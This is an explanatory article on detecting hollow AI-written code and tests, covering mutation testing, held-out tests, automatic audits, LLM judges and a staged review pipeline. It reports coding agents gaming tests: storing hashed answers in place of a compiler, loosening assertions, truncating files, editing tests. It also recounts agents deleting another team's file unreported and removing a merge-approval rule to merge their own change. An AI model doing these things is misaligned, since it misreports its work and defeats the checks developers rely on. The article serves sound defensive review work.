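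A mutant can fail one of the same tests as the real bug without closely resembling it. Wang and colleagues also compared the full sets of tests that failed on each mutant and on the real bug, using a similarity score that is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no test. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the method with fixed examples.

All of these studies used bugs in ordinary software projects or programming contests, where most of the surrounding code worked. None measured how often a low score or a surviving mutant indicates a function that does nothing, and no published study appears to have measured this for code written by agents.

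## Judging tests that an AI wrote

Body removal and mutation testing both rely on the project's tests, which coding agents often write along with the code. Mutation testing can show whether those tests would fail if the code stopped working, but not whether their expected results are right, so a reviewer has to check those separately.

### How a test can be hollow

Here are three hollow tests of the shipping function, which returns 5 for every parcel:

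```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_no_assertion():
    shop.shipping_cost(3, 500, True)

def test_copied_value():
    assert shop.shipping_cost(1, 200) == 5

def test_mocked():
    with patch("shop.shipping_cost", return_value=7):
        assert shop.shipping_cost(1, 200) == 7
```

All three pass. The first would fail only if the function crashed. The second repeats Test 1, which expects 5 instead of the correct 7. The third expects the correct price, but it replaces the function with a mock, a stand-in that returns whatever value the test specifies. It compares 7 with 7, so it would pass no matter what the function's body contained.

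Removing the function's body exposes the first and third tests, because both still pass, but not the second.

Most mocks replace something that the code depends on, such as a bank's payment service, so that the test doesn't charge a real card. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, describe a function that tries a payment up to three times and should stop once the bank accepts it. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and accepts on the second. A correct function then stops, while a faulty one calls the bank a third time. Both report success, so an assertion about the result passes either way. Only a mock assertion, which checks how the function used the mock, can catch the fault, in this case by requiring exactly two calls.

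### Why code and tests can share a mistake

A model that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misreading of the specification into both. Suppose the specification charges for "each full 100 km", but the model also counts a partial 100 km. For a 2 kg parcel sent 250 km, its code returns 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 and its test expects 11. The test passes, although the right price is 5 + 2 × 2 = 9.

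If an AI misreads a requirement 10% of the time, and it writes the code and the test from independent readings, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and not always in the same way. If it writes both from a single reading, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and the tests will catch none of those errors.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests keeps it from copying the code's output into the expected values, but the tests and the code can still rest on the same misreading of the specification. Using a different model to write the tests helps only if it makes different mistakes, and Otterson cites 2025 research arguing that language models increasingly make the same ones.

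### What agents' tests check in real projects

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that five coding agents had made to open-source projects. These contained changes to 86,156 test files. A program searched the lines that the agents had added for assertions and sorted the files by what those assertions checked:

| What the added lines check | Strength | Share of files |
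|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that a result exists, a condition is true, the code called a mock, or the output matches a saved copy | Weak | 80.2% |
| A value | Strong | 11.3% |
| An error, a type, or whether the result contains something | Strong | 2.8% |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong | 5.7% |

The 80.2% figure probably overstates how weak the tests were. If an agent edited one line of an existing test, the assertion may be on a line it didn't change. New files avoid this problem, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The study has no comparable figures for human developers.

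"Strong" describes only the form of a check. Both of the shipping function's original tests would count as strong because they compare the price with a number, even though one expects the wrong price and the other accepts any price above zero.

Strong checks were less common in work on new features (18% of files) than in bug fixes (26%) or testing tasks (25%). Projects accepted 73% of the pull requests whose tests were all weak.

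Few of the files relied only on mock assertions, but a test can use mocks alongside other checks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covers over 1.2 million commits from 2025, in 2,168 projects written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

Their program recognised mocks by names containing words such as "mock" or "fake", and it was right in 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand. It didn't check whether each mock was necessary, so the study shows that agents use more mocks, but not that they use too many. Hora and Robbes worry about overuse because if a real component changes and its mock doesn't, the test can keep passing after the program has stopped working.

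### Repairs that loosen the checks

Ning and colleagues tested how well AI systems write mocks. They took 59 Java and 106 Python test suites and removed the mocks, their responses, and the mock assertions. Six language models and three coding agents then had to write the missing parts. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, so comparing them with that model on its own shows what it gained from being able to run the tests and repair its work.

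To measure which faults the rebuilt tests could catch, the researchers made mutants in which the code repeated a call, left one out, added one, changed the order or passed a wrong value. They kept only the mutants that a mock assertion in the reference tests caught and that the ordinary assertions missed. The table shows how many of these mutants the rebuilt tests killed, counting only tests that passed on the original code:

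| System | Java: tests that passed | Java: mutants killed | Python: tests that passed | Python: mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44% | 69% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 89% | 64% | 96% | 70% |
| OpenCode | 83% | 60% | 83% | 82% |

The agents produced many more passing tests in Java, but those tests were no better at catching faults. In Python, all three agents' tests caught fewer faults than tests the model wrote alone. The comparison is inexact because each system passed a different set of tests, and the agents may have succeeded on harder ones. The choice of model also mattered. Without an agent, GPT-5.5 killed 91% of the mutants in Java and 96% in Python.

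Ning and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes get a test to pass by loosening it. In one task, from the open-source project Zipkin, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database's version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that required one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once" instead of correcting it to two, so the test passed but could no longer detect an unnecessary third call.

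They don't report how often this happened, but in the ag failures they analysed by hand, mock assertions were missing in more than 44% of cases in each language. Giving the agents ten minutes per task instead of five produced more passing tests, but the mock assertions didn't match the reference tests any better.

A reviewer can search the record of the agent's edits for assertions that the agent changed after a failed run. For each one, the reviewer should check whether the specification supports the old version or the new one.

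### Tests that must fail without the code

*SWE Atlas* uses body removal to grade tests. In 90 of its tasks, an agent writes tests for a described behaviour in an open-source project. The tests must pass on the working code and fail when a stub that does nothing replaces the relevant code. The agent must also list its tests accurately and cover every required case on a checklist written by experts. A language model grades both.

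In the results from May 2026, GPT-5.4 met all these conditions in 44% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 39% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%, each using its own company's coding tool. When all the models used the same simple tool, Opus 4.7 led with 43%, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5, reached 29%. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones and would probably score higher, since each Claude Opus release from 4.1 to 4.7 improved on the one before.

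Models passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they covered every required case on the checklist. So tests that detect a missing function can still omit required cases, especially unusual inputs.

One failure involved `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that applies a user's rules to incoming email. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that the program had already processed, so the function had nothing to do. Its test asserted that the function returned 0, that a count of calls was 0 and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions would also pass if the function's body were only `return 0`.

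The reference tests use cases with visible effects. Marking messages as read raises the call count from 0 to 2, and deleting messages reduces the mailbox from three messages to one. It is still worthwhile to test that a function does nothing when it shouldn't act, but that test needs a companion in which the function must have an effect.

*SWE Atlas* can treat a test's pass on the original code as evidence that the test's expected values are right, because that code is known to work. A reviewer of a new feature can't rely on a pass in this way, because the new code isn't yet known to work.

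### Handing survivors back to a model

A model can also strengthen weak tests if it sees which mutants they missed. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. A model writes a first set of tests.
2. A mutation tool runs them and lists the surviving mutants.
3. A model receives the survivors and writes tests to kill them.
4. The tool discards any new test that fails on the original code, then runs the rest on the remaining mutants. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no mutants survive or progress stops.

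Several systems use versions of this loop. MuTAP has one model write the tests, then shows it the mutants that survive them. Fixed rules generate these mutants. MUTGEN also puts information about mutants into the prompt. AdverTest uses two agents, one writing mutants to get past the tests and the other writing tests to kill them. According to Otterson, both agents run on the same model. Otterson's two experiments measure how much such a loop adds.

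In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for five Python modules (files of related code). A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then wrote more tests to kill the surviving mutants, for up to four rounds. On the four modules with complete results, the loop with Claude as critic killed every mutant that a single round of test writing killed, and 105 more.

But each run began with a newly written first suite, and these varied widely. On one module, Claude's first suites killed between 50 and 168 mutants. Some of the loop's advantage could therefore have come from better first suites.

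The first analysis also seemed to show that GPT was a far better critic than Claude. GPT's runs killed 217 mutants that Claude's missed, and the reverse never happened. If each of the 217 had been equally likely to favor either model, the probability of all of them favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The real cause was a 16,000-token limit on Claude's replies. Claude wrote more than GPT, so the limit cut off some of its answers. The program rejected the incomplete tests and recorded that they had killed no mutants.

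Otterson raised the limit and repeated the affected runs. In the module that had supplied 32 of the 217 mutants, the two critics now did equally well. The module with the other 185 produced no valid result, so it was left out. The only remaining difference was 5 mutants in a third module, for which the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, too weak to meet the usual 5% standard for evidence. A sceptical review of the finished analysis found the problem, which all of the program's automatic checks had missed.

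The second experiment removed the effect of a lucky first suite. Claude wrote five first suites for each of four modules, and Otterson froze them. Each critic then started with the same tests and the same list of surviving mutants.

With Claude as critic, the extra rounds killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%. The interval is rough because it comes from only four modules, two of them from the author's own projects. The 78% may also understate the critic's effect, since some survivors could have been equivalent mutants.

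GPT killed a further 18% of the surviving mutants on average, but 59% of its extra kills came from a single run. In that run, the program rejected one of Claude's replies for its format, and the new limit of 32,000 tokens cut off another. This time the program recorded the reason. GPT was cheaper, at $2.01 for its 20 runs compared with $11.14 for Claude, mostly because it wrote much less. Even $11.14 is a low price for a method that removes most survivors.

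### Why killing mutants does not validate the expected values

Otterson's program kept a new test only if it passed twice on the original code. In the first experiment, it discarded 19 tests that failed, treating their expected values as wrong. This rule is sensible if the code works, but on the shipping function it would discard a test that expects 7 and keep one that expects 5. A reviewer should read the discarded tests, because each contains either a mistake or evidence of a bug.

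The problem affects mutation scores in general. As before, P is the program, f the specified function and D the set of test inputs. Suppose each test compares the output with one exact expected value. If all the tests pass on P, the expected value for each input x must be P(x). A test then kills a mutant Q when Q(x) differs from P(x), which gives:

mutation score = (number of mutants Q with Q(x) ≠ P(x) for at least one x in D) / (number of mutants)

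The formula does not include the specified function f, so the score would stay the same if the shop changed its specification. Otterson's critic can raise the score by adding inputs that distinguish P from its mutants, but a higher score is no evidence that P(x) equals f(x).

The correct values have to come from somewhere other than the program under test:

| Source | Use for the shipping function | What it can miss |
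|---|---|---|
| The specification | Work out 5 + 1 × 2 = 7 before running the code | A misreading by whoever works it out |
| A reference program | Compare the prices with those of the shop's old system | A fault that both programs share |
| Properties | Check that express delivery costs twice as much as standard | A base charge of 6 instead of 5 |
| A person | Ask someone who sets the prices to confirm a few examples | Cases that nobody asks about |

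A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input, so a program can test it on thousands of random parcels without knowing any of the correct prices. The hollow function fails the express rule on the first try because it charges 5 for both kinds of delivery. A reference program can also check thousands of cases, and it gives the exact price for each. It works best if it comes from a different source, since a second version by the same model may repeat the first one's misreading.

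A person can confirm only a few examples, and mutants can help choose them. Suppose the original code charges for each full 100 km, and a mutant charges for each 100 km started. Both versions give the same price at 200 km, so a test at that distance can't distinguish them. At 250 km the prices differ, and someone who knows the shop's rules can say which is right.

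## Detecting memorised answers and features that fail in combination

Hollow code can pass tests that try only a few inputs, even when the expected values are correct. An agent can store the right answers for those inputs, or write features that work separately but fail together. Mutation testing tends to miss both problems because it runs the code only on inputs in the existing tests. Tests that the agent never sees are a better way to find them.

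### Two sets of tests for one specification

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how much visible tests overstate an agent's work. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification, unfinished starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests check the same features in combination. In one task, the agent builds a database that answers SQL queries. Separate visible tests join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test can combine all three in one query.

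The held-out tests add no requirements. The specification tells the agent that users will combine the features, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues then calculate:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Despite its name, the reward hacking gap also includes honest failures, where an agent tried to make the features work together and couldn't. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so the held-out score matters as much as the gap.

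### A compiler made of stored answers

Another SpecBench task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex avoided most of the work:

1. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded their outputs.
2. It stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, labelling each one with a hash of the test program, which is a short code calculated from the program's text.
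3. Its "compiler" calculated the hash of each program it received, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it.

This table passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out tests.

Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that repeatedly asks an agent for new versions and builds on the most promising one. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score, and a developer who saw only the visible scores would probably have done the same.

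### Why mutation testing would rate the table highly

The shipping function can show the problem on a small scale. Suppose its two tests expected the right prices, 7 for `shipping_cost(1, 200)` and 40 for `shipping_cost(3, 500, True)`. An agent could pass both with this code:

```python
PRICES = {(1, 200, False): 7, (3, 500, True): 40}

def shipping_cost(weight_kg, distance_km, express=False):
    return PRICES.get((weight_kg, distance_km, express), 5)
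```

The function looks up the parcel and returns 5 if the table doesn't contain it. A mutation tool could change any of the eight values in the table, the default for `express`, the returned value or the final 5. Changing a stored price makes a test fail, and so does changing a stored weight, distance or delivery type, because the function then can't find the parcel. Only the change to the final 5 survives, so the tests kill ten of the eleven mutants, for a score of 91%. If the agent had made the function raise an error for unknown parcels instead, there would be no 5 to change and the score would be 100%.

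The same reasoning applies to the stored compiler. Changing an output in the table makes a visible test fail, and changing how the program calculates hashes makes nearly every lookup fail. The genuine compiler might even score lower, because the task's 46 visible tests can't check every branch of its 7,900 lines.

No published study appears to have run mutation testing on a program like this, so this is an argument rather than a measured result. A mutation score depends only on what the code does with the tests' own inputs, and a table of stored answers does almost nothing except return outputs for those inputs.

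### Features that work only on their own

In SpecBench's SQL task, one program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each kind of operation, and each piece passed its own tests, but the pieces didn't share information about the tables. If a query joined employees to departments and then grouped the results by a column from the join, the grouping code couldn't find that column.

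A version of the shipping function could fail in the same way:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, distance_km, express=False):
    if express:
        return 10
    return 5 + weight_kg * (distance_km // 100)
```

This gives the right price for a standard 1 kg parcel over 200 km (7) and for an express parcel over 50 km (10). If the visible tests check only those two parcels, the code passes, and the tests would kill most small mutants. But the code still charges 10 for a 3 kg express parcel over 500 km, when the right price is 40. The express rule ignores weight and distance, and standard mutation operators don't add missing rules.

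Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A program with *n* features needs *n* tests to check each one separately, but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tests to check each pair. That means 45 tests for 10 features and 780 for 40, before counting combinations of three or more.

Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for their finding that large gaps grow with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000.

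Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, so newer models may do better, but every model in the study had a gap.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits like the stored compiler. Much more often, features failed in combination or the agent had missed unusual cases. A reviewer who looks only for cheating would therefore overlook most of the failures.

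### More visible tests help only sometimes

Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by showing the agent some tests that combine features, while keeping the held-out tests the same. In the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, though these figures are rough because the task has only 11 held-out tests. In the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

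An agent can learn from extra tests that it has overlooked a requirement, but the tests don't make a difficult requirement easier to meet. It could also memorise the answers to the new tests, so a reviewer still needs to keep some tests hidden from it.

Held-out tests also need to cover different kinds of input. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers checked it against a GCC collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid, and it passed every test. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of the roughly 50 held-out failures were among 61 tests that used invalid programs, such as one that passed three values to a function with two parameters. A compiler should reject these programs, but this one accepted most of them.

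The 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler works, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the GCC collection. If it passed all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

### Changing the inputs slightly

If nobody has written held-out tests, a reviewer can make some by changing the visible ones. The best changes have a right answer that is easy to work out. Under the shop's specification, a parcel sent 201 km costs the same as one sent 200 km, because only each full 100 km counts towards the price. The stored-price version charges 7 at 200 km but 5 at 201 km, so it fails the new test.

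This also works when the reviewer doesn't know the right answer. A reviewer could add a comment to each visible test program and check that the results stay the same. Adding a comment shouldn't change what a C program does, but it changes the program's hash, so a compiler that looks up stored outputs by hash would no longer find them.

Slightly changing a test's inputs is a good way to expose code that looks up stored answers for exact inputs. To find features that fail in combination, the reviewer can combine inputs from different tests, such as express delivery from one and a long distance from another, and work out the expected price from the specification.

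The random inputs from the parameter check could also raise suspicion about the stored prices, since almost all other parcels cost 5. But an agent could hide the stored prices by returning a rough estimate for parcels that aren't in the table, because every parameter would then affect the price.

### Matching constants in the code and the tests

Code that stores answers often contains the same numbers or text as the tests. A short program can list the values that appear in both:

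```python
import ast

def constants(path):
    with open(path) as file:
        tree = ast.parse(file.read())
    return {node.value for node in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}

print(constants("shop.py") & constants("test_shop.py"))
```

In the stored-price version, this finds every weight, distance and price from the two tests. A correct version needs only 5, 100, 2 and the default `False`, none of which appear in those tests.

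In real projects, many expected outputs match values in the code by accident, especially small numbers and common words. A reviewer can start with long strings and unusual numbers, and ignore values given in the specification. An expected output that appears in the code but not in the specification deserves a closer look.

A match doesn't prove that the code is hollow. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe a solution by Claude that contained several expected answers from the tests. The program calculated its result properly, then compared it with those answers to choose how many decimal places to print, because the tests required an exact format that varied from case to case. They didn't count the solution as reward hacking because the calculation was genuine.

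Matching can also miss stored answers. The compiler with stored answers contained hashes of the test programs, so a search for the programs' text would have found nothing. A search for the expected outputs might have found the stored ones, but an agent could encode those too, or write a program that reads the answers from the test file as it runs.

### Auditing solutions that already pass

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, combine several of these checks in an automatic audit. They start with solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests, and a language model works through five steps:

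1. Set up three copies of the project: one with the agent's changes, one with a known correct solution and one with no changes.
2. Split the task description into separate requirements and note which ones the tests cover.
3. Look for evidence of problems. This includes branches that no test runs, expected values written into the code, special treatment of tested inputs, and stubs behind a part that works. Mutation testing helps to find behaviour that the tests leave open.
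4. For each suspected problem, write a test that passes on the correct solution and fails on the agent's.
5. Report what is wrong, which requirement it violates and why the original tests missed it.

A second model then compares each new test with the task description and rejects any that checks for behaviour the description doesn't require. This stops the audit from penalising a solution merely for differing from the correct one.

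In one task, a program had to save compressed snapshots of its state, and a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code cut bytes off the end of the first file until it was small enough, with a comment that began "Just force it to be strictly smaller". The test passed, but the cut file could not be decompressed. A test that restored the snapshot would have exposed the problem.

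The audit found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) from five benchmarks. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from real Python projects, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where the audit covered only 28 solutions. The violations include missed requirements in code that otherwise works, so 34.4% is not the rate of hollow code. Language models wrote and judged the new tests, but anyone can rerun a test to confirm that a solution fails it.

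This study also provides the closest measured evidence of what mutants miss. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS, an earlier method that strengthens tests without using any agent's solutions, partly by adding tests that reject mutants of the correct solution. It caught 9.9% of the solutions that the full audit rejected. A reduced version of their own method, which audits a few solutions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. The comparison favours their approach because their full audit determined which solutions counted as wrong. For each method, the full audit confirmed only about half of the rejections.

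This procedure is hard to use in ordinary work, mainly because it requires a known correct solution, which a reviewer of a new feature usually doesn't have.

### Asking a language model to judge the code

A language model can also read a solution and judge whether it cheats. EvilGenie tested this on 154 hard problems from programming contests. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest.

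On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. But only 12 of the 308 solutions were confirmed cases of reward hacking, too few to rank the best judges. Gabor and colleagues also checked few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so some reward hacking may have gone undetected.

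Held-out tests added little. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three relied on a shortcut that worked for only some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all by Claude, passed every test, including the held-out ones.

This seems to conflict with SpecBench, where held-out tests exposed failures that the visible tests had missed. The two studies differ mainly in how they chose the held-out tests. EvilGenie used a random sample of each problem's existing tests, which shared the weaknesses of the visible ones, whereas SpecBench deliberately used a different kind of test that combined features.

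A small random sample of tests can easily miss a shortcut. If a shortcut fails on 5% of the inputs that the held-out tests are drawn from, there is a 60% chance that ten independent tests all miss it, by the same formula as in the parameter check. Drawing more tests from the same inputs won't help if none of those inputs trigger the fault.

Program size also matters. A contest solution is short enough for a judge to read in full and notice a list of stored answers. In a database with tens of thousands of lines of code, the problem may be a missing connection between two pieces of code that are each correct. Running a query that combines the two features is a much more direct way to find this than reading the code.

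Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that judges do worse on larger projects. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the specification, so any solution that passes must violate it and is a definite example of cheating on which to test judges. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On real software projects with many files, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%.

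The judges accepted some agents' excuses. In one task, the agent had to replace outdated database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated setting. The agent followed the test and described this as keeping compatibility with older versions. The judge agreed, although the change contradicted the task. These judges are now old models, and current ones may be harder to fool.

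### How often models cheat

ImpossibleBench also measures how often agents cheat when honest work can't pass the tests. In one version, the researchers changed a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents not to edit the tests and to stop if they found one that was wrong.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software-project tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed value. The agents edited the tests, checked for the exact test inputs, or counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer to match. In one case, GPT-5 returned a special object that counted as equal to any text. Mutation testing would probably expose this, because changing the text inside the object wouldn't make a test fail.

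Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but they could still write code for specific test inputs.

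Agents also copy each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. A team that finds a memorised answer should therefore remove it from the shared record before other agents continue.

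The most recent comparison of models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

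| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover much more than memorised answers. Gray Swan also counts an agent as cheating if it reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or oversteps its authority (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Held-out tests of the agent's code might not detect that kind of cheating. A model with a low cheating rate can also still write features that fail in combination, since that often involves no cheating.

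## Combining the checks in the review of AI-written code

Every check described so far misses some hollow code and flags some good code. A team that uses several of them has to decide which to run first, which results should block a change automatically, and which need a person's judgement.

### A sequence from cheap to costly

Before the agent starts, someone else should write down the required behaviour and a few expected results. For the shipping function, these could be the prices 7 and 40 and the rule that express delivery doubles the total. A build server, which runs checks on every proposed change, can then do most of the work:

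| Step | Who runs it | What blocks the change | What goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile, run the visible tests and look for edits to protected files | Build server | Any failure or any such edit | Requests to change a protected file |
| 2. Scan for stubs and unused code | Build server | A stub in a function that the specification requires | Other stubs, and functions that nothing calls |
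| 3. Change one parameter at a time | Build server | No effect on inputs where the specification requires one | Other parameters that seem to have no effect |
| 4. Remove function bodies, then single statements | Build server | Nothing | Survivors in changed functions |
| 5. Run mutation testing on changed lines | Build server | Nothing | Survivors, grouped by function |
| 6. Run held-out tests | A person or agent that did not write the code | A failure, if a person has confirmed the expected value | Disputed failures and unclear requirements |
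| 7. Read the evidence and the agent's report | A person | A required feature that is missing or doesn't work | |

Steps 4 and 5 don't block a change because most surviving mutants point to weak tests rather than hollow code. The reviewer can still ask for a better test before accepting the change.

The low-effort steps also reduce later work, since there is no point in mutating a function that the scan has already identified as a stub. Held-out tests come late because they take effort to write, but they are often quick to run, so a team that already has them can run them right after step 1.

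Thoughtworks notes that agents can now run mutation testing while they work. This can help an agent improve its tests, but the build server should still repeat the run so that the agent isn't the only one checking its work.

No published study appears to have tested a full sequence like this one. The order is based on how much effort each check takes and what it is known to miss.

### Keeping the checks out of the author's reach

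An agent that can edit the checks can pass them without improving the code. The author of a change, whether a person or an agent, should therefore not be able to edit the checks, their settings or their lists of exemptions. The build server can enforce this by loading all three from the approved version of the project instead of from the proposed change.

Some exemptions are in the code itself, such as a comment that turns off a warning. In one real session, an agent chose to turn off type checking in the test files with a comment, because this was quicker than fixing the type errors. The server can list every new comment of this kind for a person to approve.

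The agent's account also needs limited permissions. In another real session, a project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge code into its main branch. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own change and restored the requirement. Denying the account permission to change the branch's rules would have prevented this, but making files read-only would not have.

### Why most alarms can be false

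Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when hollow code is rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project has 2,000 functions, of which 5% are hollow. A check finds 80% of the hollow functions and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- Of the 100 hollow functions, it flags 80.
- Of the 1,900 other functions, it flags 190.

Only 80 of the 270 alarms, or 30%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of functions is hollow, and the check flags a share *s* of the hollow functions and a share *f* of the others, then:

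share of alarms that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If only 1% of the functions were hollow, the same check would give 16 true alarms and 198 false ones, so about 7% of the alarms would be right.

Watanabe and colleagues asked GPT-4o which functions developers would delete during review, and also trained their own model to predict this from 23 simple features, such as a function's length and the number of words in its name. Their model found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only 4.9% of the functions it flagged had been deleted. Developers had individually deleted about 1.6% of the functions, or about 200 of 12,200, so the model would have to flag roughly 3,300 functions to find about 160 of those 200 deletions.

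The paper's main result is an AUC of 87.1%, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen deleted function above a randomly chosen surviving one. AUC doesn't reflect how rare deletions are. A flag from the model would be a poor reason to block a change, but it could help a reviewer decide what to read first, since the 27% of functions the model flags include more than four fifths of those that developers deleted.

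### Requiring two signals to agree

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it has the same invented rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If both checks must flag a function to raise an alarm, 64 of the 80 hollow functions that the first check found remain (80%), along with 19 of its 190 false alarms (10%).

The benefit shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose that 95 of each check's 190 false alarms are the same framework functions, which both checks flag because no line of the application calls them. Their other false alarms overlap by chance in only about 5 functions, so 100 false alarms remain:

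| What raises an alarm | Hollow functions found, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Either of two independent checks | 96 | 361 | 21% |
| Both of two independent checks | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Both checks, with half of their false alarms in common | 64 | 100 | 39% |

Requiring agreement also raises the number of missed hollow functions from 20 to 36. A team can therefore require two signals before blocking a change automatically, and have a person review functions with only one signal.

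Two checks are likely to fail in the same cases if they use the same evidence. Body removal and mutation testing both run the project's tests, so one weak test can let mutants from both survive. Statement deletion and the parameter check are a better pair because the parameter check uses random inputs instead of the project's tests. In the hollow shipping function, the tests still pass without the loop, and random inputs show that the weight has no effect. If the function were correct but poorly tested, the deletion might still survive, but the random inputs would show that the weight affects the result.

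Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, combine two kinds of evidence in this way. They studied three known tricks that make pytest, a common Python testing tool, report success for wrong code. They count a solution as a confirmed hack only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. A static detector finds one of the tricks in the code.
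2. The code passes the ordinary test run but fails a stricter one, which calls the function directly on the same inputs without using pytest.

Neither condition alone is enough to show that a solution is a hack. The detector might find a trick that never runs or that a correct solution didn't need, and a solution might fail the stricter run for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 solutions that met both conditions, covering two of the three tricks, and all 400 were hacks.

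That inspection can't measure how many hacks the criterion misses. Some of their models stored the expected answers in the code, and that code passes both runs because both use the same inputs.

### Whether agents repair the code or remove it

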